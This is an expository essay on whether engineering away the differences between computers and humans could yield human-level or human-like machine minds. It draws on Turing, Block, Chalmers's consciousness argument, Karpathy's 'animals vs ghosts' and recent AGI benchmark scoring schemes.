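# Removing the differences between computers and humans as a path to human-level machine minds

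## What it means for a machine to be human-level, human-like, or a mind

Human-level artificial intelligence would be a machine that can do intellectual work at least as well as people do. Computer scientists have pursued it since the 1950s, and one common reason for expecting them to succeed is that each difference between computers and humans looks like an engineering problem. A program may have no lasting memory and no body, and it may need far more examples than a child gets. Engineers have closed similar gaps before, and according to this argument, if they keep doing so, they will eventually build a machine with a human-level mind. Sceptics expect machines to stay unlike people however capable they become, or to become capable minds of some other kind, because the pressures that shape a machine differ from those that shaped the brain.

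From the beginning, this field has mixed two aims, simulating human thought and building machines that can do human work. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver in 1961 as "a program that simulates human thought". Nils Nilsson, in 2006, wanted machines that could do every job people do for pay. A program could do all those jobs without simulating human thought, and a faithful simulation of one average person would do few of them well.

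### How an AI system is made and run

The systems most often at issue are language models, programs that take in text (and often images and sound) and produce text. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. Developers train a model instead of writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, explains that training runs the network on examples and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to improve it.

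The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the network is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of one, in a stretch of text. It does this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the procedure strengthens whatever led to a reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so the reward doesn't require a human judge.

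After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The growing text serves as short-term memory. It holds the user's question, any documents, the model's replies and, in what developers call reasoning systems, a "chain of thought", the intermediate steps that the model writes out before answering. The conversation doesn't change the network, so the next one starts from the same weights unless developers have released an updated version. Developers can also connect a model to a database of recent facts without changing its weights.

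A person has no such division between training and use. The brain keeps changing with experience, so even sitting an exam changes a person slightly. It learns through a body that moves, gets hungry and can get hurt, and it has one lifetime to learn from rather than a large share of everything people have written. Evolution supplied much of its initial structure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's training objective as the counterpart of evolutionary pressure. The task of predicting the next token helps explain a language model's behavior, much as aerodynamics helps explain a bird's flight.

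### Level with whom?

Human-level performance means doing a stated range of tasks at least as well as people do, by any method. Because people differ, this requires choosing which people to compare against. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard for AGI, or artificial general intelligence. It divides human ability into ten areas worth ten points each and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a model with such uneven scores doesn't meet the definition, however high its best scores are, because the definition requires it to match the adult in every area.

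In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose giving the same tasks to machines and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A machine's score in each of ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. One milestone they describe is a system that scores above the sample's median in all ten.

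Most of the people whose scores set the standard would fail this test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities do correlate to some extent, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, the share would rise only to one in eleven. Dietrich and colleagues similarly suspect that there may be no typical human mind, because memory, mental imagery and personality vary so widely and so many people are excellent at one thing and poor at another.

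Failing such a test, then, does not show that the test-taker has no mind. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy known in the literature as H.M. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes his examination nineteen months later. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, and a long series of tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But his memory quotient, on a scale where 100 is average, was 67. He gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember the doctor he had spoken to just before entering the room. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could retain information for only about 30 seconds. *Memory as Social Glue* describes a similar case, K.C., who lost nearly all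 of his hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, after a motorcycle accident in 1981 but kept his intellect, language and working memory.

Both men still had minds, if a mind is an organised set of capacities to perceive, learn, reason and act. But the loss was a relevant difference, meaning one that affects what a person or machine can do or what kind of mind it has. H.M., for example, could no longer recognise the hospital staff.

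Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "amnesia" for the same gap in language models. The comparison is fair up to a point. H.M. could still learn new motor skills, and, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, he formed a mental map of his house by walking through it every day. A model with fixed weights doesn't retain even that kind of learning. However, its working text can hold an entire software project, which is much more than 30 seconds' worth.

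### The same behaviour by another route

A machine's cognition is human-like if it reaches results by processes that resemble human ones, regardless of how well it performs. The evidence for this is similar errors, similar learning curves or similar internal structure. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test without any such process. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

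Suppose a Turing test lasts an hour. Only a limited amount can be typed in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. The judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the intelligence in its answers is the programmers'. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

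Block accepts that intelligence could rest on processes unlike ours. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as people do but whose psychology works quite differently, and he says that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". He thinks the lookup machine fails because its processing lacks a certain richness, but he admits that he cannot say much about what the richness is, which is the weak point in his argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. Even if that is right, the aunt and the list still produce the same words by entirely different processes, which is enough to show that performing like a human differs from being like one.

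The example proves less about real systems than people sometimes suppose. If the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of a hundred turns, the list would need 10^100 branches, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A language model cannot be such a list. Its weights can store only a tiny fraction of the conversations it can carry on, so it must be working out replies that nobody stored.

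Experiments can test whether a machine works out its answers as people do, and the result can change from task to task. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in ordinary text. A person who can count to 30 does not have this problem. Yet when the same model estimated probabilities, its estimates broke the rules of probability theory in much the same pattern as human estimates do.

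Shared errors are better evidence of likeness than equal scores, but they can mislead too. Researchers built Centaur by further training a language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychological experiments. It predicts human choices well, including mistakes. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so its agreement with people is not independent evidence of a shared mechanism. On one standard decision task, they found that other language models came about as close to human behaviour without special training, given only information about how the task works. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of seeing human-level output and concluding that the machine produced it the way a human would.

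### Consciousness

Most of the difficulty about consciousness concerns phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to taste coffee or be in pain. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish it from access consciousness, which a system has to the extent that it can use its own information to reason, report and act. They allow that AI systems may already have some access consciousness.

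Phenomenal consciousness can exist without any performance, as in a patient with complete locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but shows no outward sign of it. Good performance is also poor evidence of experience in a machine that learned from human writing, since it will produce the sentences of a conscious being whether or not it feels anything. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines the main theories with the evidence about current language models. The resulting probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8 depending on their assumptions, so it shows how much the assumptions matter but doesn't establish whether the models are conscious. They regard intelligence and consciousness as separable in principle, though they suspect that some of the features needed for general intelligence are also criteria in theories of consciousness.

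### At which level does a difference matter?

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study anything that processes information: the problem it solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the machinery that carries out the procedure (the implementational level). Chandaria and colleagues use the example of sorting a list of names. The problem is to put the names in order. One procedure, bubble sort, goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Another, merge sort, splits the list into halves, sorts each half and merges them. The machinery can be a laptop, or a person with a stack of index cards.

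Each state of a system's machinery carries out one procedure, and each procedure solves one problem, but different machinery can carry out the same procedure, and different procedures can solve the same problem. An exact copy of a brain's workings would therefore run the same procedures and solve the same problems, while a machine that copied only the brain's outputs might share neither its procedures nor its machinery.

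Psychologists also have to infer how the human mind works from behaviour. They once took certain human behaviour as evidence that the mind applies rules to symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this evidence has weakened because neural networks now behave in similar ways.

Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level for consciousness as the coarsest description that keeps every distinction relevant to consciousness. The same idea can be applied to performance and human-likeness. For performance, the critical level is mostly the problem to be solved, such as putting a list of names in order. The procedure also matters because some procedures take many more steps than others. Sorting a thousand names can take about half a million comparisons with bubble sort, but never more than about nine thousand with merge sort. For human-like cognition,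 the critical level is the procedure, so a silicon chip can replace cells if the steps are the same. Theories disagree about the critical level for consciousness. Computational functionalism holds that the procedure is enough, while other theories require a certain physical causal structure, a living body, or a body engaged with its surroundings.

Lacking a body limits a machine's performance only on tasks that require one. It may or may not change how the machine reasons, and on some theories it rules out experience altogether. Fixed weights make a machine's way of working different from a human's, and they affect its performance when a task involves more text than fits in its context window.

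### Removing a difference and working around it

A difference between a machine and humans can be removed or compensated for. Removing it means changing the machine so that it has the human property it lacked. Compensating for it means getting the result by other means while the difference stays. Similarly, someone who is bad at long multiplication can practise until she is good at it, which removes the difference between her and a person who is good at arithmetic. If she uses a calculator instead, her answers will be right, but her own ability won't change, and the gap will return whenever she doesn't have the calculator.

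Much recent engineering compensates for the differences between models and humans without removing them. Developers make up for the lack of lasting memory by giving the model a very long context window, and for unreliable recall by letting it search for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and they are inadequate for work that builds up over days or weeks. A component that kept adjusting the model's weights from experience would come much closer to removing the difference in memory.

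Burnell and colleagues are less strict and would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Dietrich and colleagues stress that people rely on notebooks, phones and colleagues nearly all the time. A ban on aids would disqualify much of human achievement. Compensation should therefore count towards a machine's performance wherever it holds up, but it cannot make the machine more human-like, because the process still differs. The complaint about long texts is that the compensation does not hold up for long enough.

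Some differences favor computers. Engineers first built computers because people are slow and unreliable at calculation, and no one proposes to remove that advantage. In practice, "removing the differences" means removing the machine's deficits, which would leave a system with human abilities and some that humans lack.

One question is therefore whether removing the differences, and compensating for those that prove too hard to remove, will bring machines to human-level performance. Another is whether doing so will produce a human-like mind, one that gets its results in something like the way people do. Compensation can help with the first but not the second, so answering yes to one leaves the other open.

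## The argument for removing differences one at a time

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, also contains an early version of the argument that no difference between machines and people has to be permanent. In it, the British mathematician Alan Turing replied to critics who would grant that machines could do everything he described but say that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

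Turing thought that critics seldom gave reasons for these claims and were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly and could each do only one narrow job, so people assumed all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Many of these machines' limits came from their small storage, which engineers could enlarge. Until shortly before he wrote, few machines could store even a thousand digits, and a machine that stores so little cannot behave in many different ways.

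Turing also answered some of the examples individually. A judge might identify a machine by setting it sums, because it would never get one wrong. Turing's first solution was to program deliberate mistakes, which hides the difference without removing it. Later in the paper he pointed out that learned skills never give perfectly certain results, so a machine that had to learn could make mistakes without being programmed to make them.

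Turing was content to leave other differences alone. Nerve signals vary continuously and a digital computer's do not, but he thought a judge could not take advantage of this. Suppose the computer has to imitate an analogue calculator whose answers are slightly off. If asked for the value of pi, it could answer 3.14 about half the time and a nearby number otherwise, and the judge would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Engineers might also be able to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but Turing thought it would be "idiotic" to try.

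None of this shows that machines will acquire every X. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and his complaint about careless generalisation also applies to optimists who conclude from the Xs machines have already acquired that they will acquire the rest. Engineers tend to solve the easier problems first, so the problems they have solved are not representative of those that remain.

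### A machine that goes to school

Turing proposed a way to proceed. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in his test. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his speed would need fifty years to fill that storage, and he wanted a faster method.

Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from the state of the mind at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then the starting program would be short.

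The first child machine would probably be a poor one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it. This method removes differences between the machine and a human without requiring a complete list of them at the start.

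Turing was not much worried about the machine's lack of a body, although it could not fill the coal scuttle and other children would make fun of it at school. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate with each other. Turing was less sure where to begin. Some people favoured an abstract activity such as chess, while others would give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English. He thought researchers should try both.

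Five years later, the proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name and a more ambitious starting assumption. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes the proposal's conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This assumes both that people can say exactly what intelligence consists of and that a machine can do whatever they describe. A simulation often performs as well as the real thing. Rapaport points out that a program that writes music in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not it is good.

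### Chalmers asks what is missing

The philosopher David Chalmers gave this kind of argument a stricter form in a November 2022 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The *Boston Review* published the talk the following August. A few months before the talk, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said that Google's language model LaMDA 2 was sentient, partly because the model said so. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) gives little weight to such reports. When another tester changed one of Lemoine's questions to ask GPT-3 whether it wanted people to know that it was *not* sentient, some of its answers agreed with that too.

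Chalmers is more interested in the case against consciousness in language models. He asks anyone who makes that case to name a feature X and argue both that the models lack X and that a system without X probably isn't conscious. Unlike Turing's critics, who could simply say "never", a critic who accepts Chalmers's terms has to say what is missing, and engineers can then try to build it. Chalmers considers six candidates for X.

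Some philosophers think consciousness requires biology, either living, carbon-based tissue or a kind of electrochemical processing that silicon chips lack. Chalmers believes that what matters is how the parts connect, whatever they are made of. Biology is the only candidate he sets aside instead of turning into an engineering task.

**Senses and a body.** A model that learns only from text cannot see or move. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and others have argued that a system needs a connection to its surroundings before its words can mean anything. Chalmers doubts this, because a thinker with no senses could still reason about mathematics or its own existence. He also cites evidence that models trained only on text sometimes represent colours and space in the same arrangement as models trained on sensory data. He challenges engineers to build systems that perceive, speak and act in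 rich virtual worlds.

**World models and self-models.** A world model is an internal representation of how things are outside the system, and a self-model is a representation of the system's own states. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" think the models have neither and only imitate the statistics of text. Chalmers replies that the goal of training does not determine what a trained network does internally. Natural selection favours only fitness, yet it produced eyes and wings. Similarly, a network that has to predict conversations about the New York subway would do better with a model of the subway. There is some experimental evidence that networks form such models. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on the moves of Othello games and found signs that it represented the board's 64 squares internally and used this representation to choose its next move.

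Chalmers thought the self-models of 2022 were poor, but there has been some progress since. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted a concept directly into a model's internal activity. The model reported an "injected thought" before it had written anything about the concept.

In a recurrent network, signals loop back, so earlier activity keeps influencing later activity. According to several theories, consciousness requires such loops. Transformers, which almost all current language models use, mostly pass signals in one direction. They have a limited loop, because each word the model produces becomes part of its next input. Many earlier language models were recurrent throughout. The challenge is to build models with genuine recurrence and memory.

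According to global workspace theory, the brain has a workspace of limited capacity that gathers information from many unconscious modules and makes it available to all of them, and whatever enters this workspace is conscious. Standard language models do not seem to have one, but some systems that combine text, images and sound pass everything through a smaller shared space that looks much like one. Chalmers adds that a machine with plenty of capacity might not need such a bottleneck. If so, the workspace is a consequence of the brain's limits, and engineers would gain nothing by copying it.

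**Unified agency.** A language model can take on many characters and does not seem to have stable goals or beliefs of its own. Some people think consciousness requires more unity than that. Chalmers observes that people with dissociative identity disorders are highly disunified but still conscious. He also suggests that developers could train a system from scratch on data from a single person, though he has ethical reservations about doing so.

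He considers recurrence, the workspace and unified agency the strongest objections, because it is plausible both that consciousness requires these features and that the models of the time lacked them. But he regards every objection as temporary, except perhaps biology. Simple systems with most of the features already existed when he gave the talk.

Finally, if engineers built all of this into one system and someone still denied that it was conscious, Chalmers would ask again what X is missing and whether engineers could build that too.

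The question helps make a vague doubt specific, but it is weaker as an argument. A critic can answer "biology", which was on the list from the start but which Chalmers never offered to build. A critic can also say that nobody understands consciousness well enough to know what is missing, and Chalmers allows that there may be unknown requirements. If nobody can name a missing requirement, that is some evidence that there isn't one, but only to the extent that people would have found it by now if it existed.

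### Working through the numbers

Chalmers gives rough figures and warns readers not to take them too seriously. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires each of the six features. If the six are independent, the chance that it requires none of them is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. A system that lacks all six could be conscious only if none is required, so its chance of being conscious is at most about 9%.

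Independence means that learning that consciousness requires one feature would not change the odds for the others, which is unlikely. For example, global workspace theory also gives a role to recurrent processing, so evidence for the theory would make both requirements more probable. When requirements tend to be true or false together, the chance that all of them are false goes up. If the six features came in three pairs, and consciousness required both features in a pair or neither, the chance that it required none of the six would be (2/3)^3, about 30%. If it required either all six or none, the chance would be 67%. Chalmers accepts that the dependence raises the figure somewhat, but he also thinks that requirements nobody has considered could lower it. He puts the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at somewhere under 10%.

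His estimate for future systems is higher. He thinks it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that, within a decade, developers will build systems that have all the features except biology and behave about as capably as animals that people take to be conscious. He gives at least a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious, which makes the combined chance at least 25%.

That multiplication does not assume independence, since the second figure is the chance of consciousness given that the systems exist. But both figures are harder to justify than they look. If progress on the five remaining features were independent, each would need about an 87% chance of success for all five to have a 50% chance (0.87^5 is roughly 0.5). As for the second figure, if there is a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires biology, a silicon system with everything else cannot be more than 67% likely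 to be conscious. To reach 50%, one has to be 75% confident that the other five features are enough if biology is unnecessary, which is a lot of confidence given that Chalmers says the list may be incomplete.

### From conscious to human-level

Chalmers distinguishes consciousness from human-level intelligence. Researchers broadly agree that cats and mice are conscious, so consciousness is in some respects the lower bar. His list of features therefore cannot simply be reused for human-level ability. A mouse is alive, has senses, a body and feedback loops in its brain, and pursues its own goals. It arguably has a world model and a workspace too, but it cannot do an accountant's job. A machine with all of these features might be no more capable than a mouse, and mouse-level capacities are one of the targets Chalmers sets for engineers. Conversely, a machine might do an accountant's job without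 a workspace or goals of its own.

Applying his method to human-level ability therefore requires a different list, one that includes lasting memory and learning from few examples. It also requires a separate reason to believe that machines can have everything on that list.

Rapaport offers such a reason. He treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, meaning that a computer could do it by following a procedure. Showing that something is not computable takes a mathematical proof, like the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No proof that human cognition is uncomputable has won similar acceptance, so Rapaport sees no logical reason why AI should fail to match it.

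The best-known attempts start from results in mathematical logic, some of them Turing's own, which show that any given machine will answer some questions about machines wrongly or never answer them. Turing replied in 1950 that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. People also give many wrong answers, and a question that one machine can't answer correctly may be easy for another.

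Rapaport says this defence is not about physical limits, and a task can be computable even when every known way of doing it takes far too long. He concludes only that there is no known logical obstacle to human-level AI, which could be true even if nobody ever works out how to build it.

### Animals and ghosts

Chalmers treats each missing feature as something developers can add to a language model. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, is less sure where the additions would lead. His *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) responds to an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who wants to build something close to Turing's child machine. Sutton's ideal system would skip pretraining on human text and learn continually from its own interactions with the world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*,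 he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

Karpathy doubts that animals are a good precedent for learning from scratch. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could never do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution must have supplied most of that skill. If human infants are similar, a child's brain is much less blank than the notebook Turing compared it to. Developers are not going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on huge amounts of internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives the network a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

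Later that month, in *AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised an objection with Karpathy. Patel argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to provide a method for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining provides both the method and the knowledge, and that models might be better off with less of the knowledge.

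Karpathy calls language models ghosts because he sees them as a different kind of intelligence from animals, one that begins by imitating documents. He considers two outcomes possible and does not choose between them. Developers may be able to tune the models further and further toward animals, so that only their starting points differ. Or the models may diverge further and stay permanently unlike animals while still being useful enough to change the world, much as planes fly without becoming birds.

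He leaned more towards similarity in the interview with Patel, where he compared AI systems with the brain part by part. He compared the transformer to the cortex, because both can learn from many kinds of input, and a model's written reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex. Reinforcement learning reminded him of the basal ganglia. He found no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, part of what H.M. lost, or to the amygdala, which he associated with emotion and instinct. He thought engineers might be able to skip the cerebellum. He also predicted that developers would "converge on a similar architecture cognitively", even though their process was very different from evolution.

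These comparisons are loose, since they match parts only by what they roughly do. Karpathy knows this, and said he was not sure anyone should be trying to build an analogue of the brain. In a later post, *The space of minds*, he put more stress on how differently the pressures of training and evolution shape a mind.

### The argument in four premises

With these pieces in place, the argument can take a standard form:

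1. People can identify the relevant differences between machines and humans.
2. Engineers can remove each of those differences.
3. A machine with all of them removed would have a human-level mind.
4. People will in fact remove them.

If all four are true, people will build a machine with a human-level mind.

The plausibility of premises 1 and 3 depends on which differences are on the list. If the list contained every relevant difference, a machine without any of them would have to match a person, so premise 3 would be true almost by definition. But premise 1 would be very hard to establish, because nobody could be sure that the list was complete. If the list contains only the differences that people have noticed so far, premise 1 is easy to establish, but premise 3 becomes the bold claim that nothing else matters. The argument has to use the same list throughout, and it looks stronger than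 it is when someone defends premise 1 with the short list and premise 3 with the complete one.

If people cannot identify all the relevant differences, engineers might remove every difference they know of and find that the machine still falls short, without knowing why. Nobody could then use the argument to predict success, but success would still be possible. Evolution produced human minds without a list to work from. Turing expected the teacher of a child machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, and training could remove a difference that nobody has described.

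If one of the differences cannot be removed, engineers may still reach human-level performance by compensating for it, as aircraft designers compensate for the lack of flapping wings, but this would not produce a human-like mind. And if the machine lacks something that consciousness requires, it will not be conscious, however well it performs.

Even if Premise 2 is true and engineers can remove each difference, they may not be able to remove them all from the same machine. An engineer can make an aircraft lighter or give it bigger fuel tanks, but each change makes the other harder. Chalmers sees the problem, and his closing question assumes that a single system meets all of his challenges.

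A machine could also have every human property on the list and still lack a human-level mind, which would make premise 3 false. It might have too little of each property. Chalmers notes that Perceiver IO, a system that handles several kinds of input and output, arguably already had senses, a body, a workspace and a form of recurrence, but nobody mistakes it for a person. The parts might also fail to work together. Or the machine might need an upbringing. In Turing's scheme, even a perfect child machine has only the mind of a child until someone teaches it, so removing the differences in design would be only half of the job.

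Finally, people may be able to do all this and choose not to. If premise 4 is false, the argument supports only a claim about what is possible, not a forecast. In Turing's strawberries example, nobody would bother. More seriously, Chalmers says his list of challenges could equally serve as a set of red flags, and he would be especially cautious about building unified agents. He still expects researchers to pursue much of the programme, whether or not they think of it as work on consciousness, because the same features may make systems more capable.

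The premise is most plausible for differences that limit useful work. Karpathy says he aims to build useful things, and a developer who shares that aim will remove a difference when doing so is the cheapest way to a better product, and otherwise compensate for it. A machine without lasting memory is less useful at work, so developers have a strong reason to give it one. They have much less reason to give it an infancy, a fear of death or a taste for strawberries. If any of those affects the kind of mind a machine has, the machine could reach human-level performance and still not think as people do.

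## Can the differences that matter be listed?

We can test the argument's first premise, that people can identify the relevant differences between machines and humans, by looking at lists people have already made. Some are old enough to compare with what happened later.

### Ten differences from 2007

In *10 Important Differences Between Brains and Computers* (2007), Chris Chatham, a graduate student in cognitive neuroscience, warned psychologists against taking the comparison too literally. Because computers have a separate memory, for example, some psychologists had looked for a "memory area" in the brain, but regions such as the hippocampus turned out to be important for imagination and navigation too. Chatham thought understanding the differences might also be crucial for creating artificial intelligence. In *10 Reconciliations between Brains and Computers* (2008), the writer Lincoln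 Cannon answered each of Chatham's points.

| Chatham's difference | Cannon's reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brains are analogue and computers digital | A digital system can simulate an analogue one in fine detail | Leading models still run on digital chips |
| Brains find memories by content, computers by address | Internet search already finds things by content | Transformers look up earlier text by content, on chips that still use addresses |
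| Brains do many things in parallel, computers one at a time | Chips were gaining more processors | Developers train models on tens of thousands of chips at once |
| Brains have no fixed speed or central clock | A computer's parts run at different speeds | Chips still have clocks |
| Short-term memory holds pointers to long-term memory, while RAM, a computer's working memory, holds copies of data | Engineers could change RAM, or it might work better as it is | RAM still holds copies of data |
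| Mind and brain do not divide into software and hardware | Software is also a physical pattern in hardware | The same weights can still run on many machines |
| Synapses are far more complex than logic gates | Many gates together can imitate a synapse | Most networks use a single number in place of a synapse |
| The same parts of the brain process and store information | A computer can simulate a processor that modifies itself | Most chips still keep the two apart |
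| The brain organises and repairs itself | Some programs already evolved in response to their surroundings | Networks organise themselves in training, then usually stop |
| Brains have bodies | So do computers, and they were gaining cameras and wheels | Most leading models have no body |
| Bonus: the brain is much bigger than any current computer | A $1,000 computer would match a brain by about 2033 | Developers have made computers and networks much larger |

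Five of the ten differences turned out not to matter for performance on a very wide range of tasks: analogue signals, the lack of a clock, the workings of short-term memory, the unity of mind and brain, and the complexity of synapses. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model released in September 2026 scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Like other language models, it differs from a brain in all five ways. These differences are mostly in the machinery (Marr's implementational level), and some could still matter for consciousness.

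Cannon was right that the complexity of synapses would not stop progress, but he expected engineers to simulate synapses in more and more detail. Instead, developers found that they could leave out most of the detail. They did narrow the differences in size, parallel processing and lookup by content.

The other three may still matter. Chatham's points about combined memory and processing and self-organisation both relate to the lack of lasting memory, because a network with fixed weights does not change as it works. Cannon counted the keyboard and mouse as a computer's body parts, but this removes the difference only by using "body" more loosely, since a computer with a keyboard still can't carry a cup across a room.

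### Ingredients of human learning

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues proposed a set of "core ingredients" for machines that learn and think in a more human way. They started from what people can do instead of what brains are made of.

Two of the ingredients appear in infancy. Intuitive physics lets a baby keep track of objects and rule out paths that no object could take. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues regard both as causal models, which represent what makes things happen as well as what tends to happen together. Another ingredient is compositionality, the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who knows about bicycles and boats can understand a pedal boat at once. The last is learning-to-learn, in which earlier tasks make new ones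 quicker to learn. Compositionality and learning-to-learn are meant to explain how people form rich models of the world from little experience.

A computer could have any of these ingredients without being built like a brain. But the list is mainly about human-like cognition. A machine that lacked an ingredient might still match people's performance by learning from far more data, which would compensate for the difference without removing it.

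### Lists that are also tests

Two more recent lists include a way to measure machines' progress. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out the six physical or sensory ones. The table gives two models' scores out of ten for each remaining ability.

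| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Give the shape of a molecule | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a person said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
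| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The weights are a matter of judgment. Keeping a musical beat is worth one point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that a model could score 90 with no lasting memory. They recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

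Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using an ordinary average for the total score because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The ordinary average of 100 and 0 is 50, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0. Fourati averages the results of a range of rules, from the ordinary average to one that penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does. On this measure, GPT-5 drops from 58 (Fourati's figure for its ordinary average) to 24, and GPT-4 from 27 to 7.

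The stricter measure is partly arbitrary too. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. When that number is a millionth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. If it were 1% of full marks, the mean would be about 39%, though the model's memory would be no better. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, are 10% to 18%, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because the puzzles don't test lasting memory.

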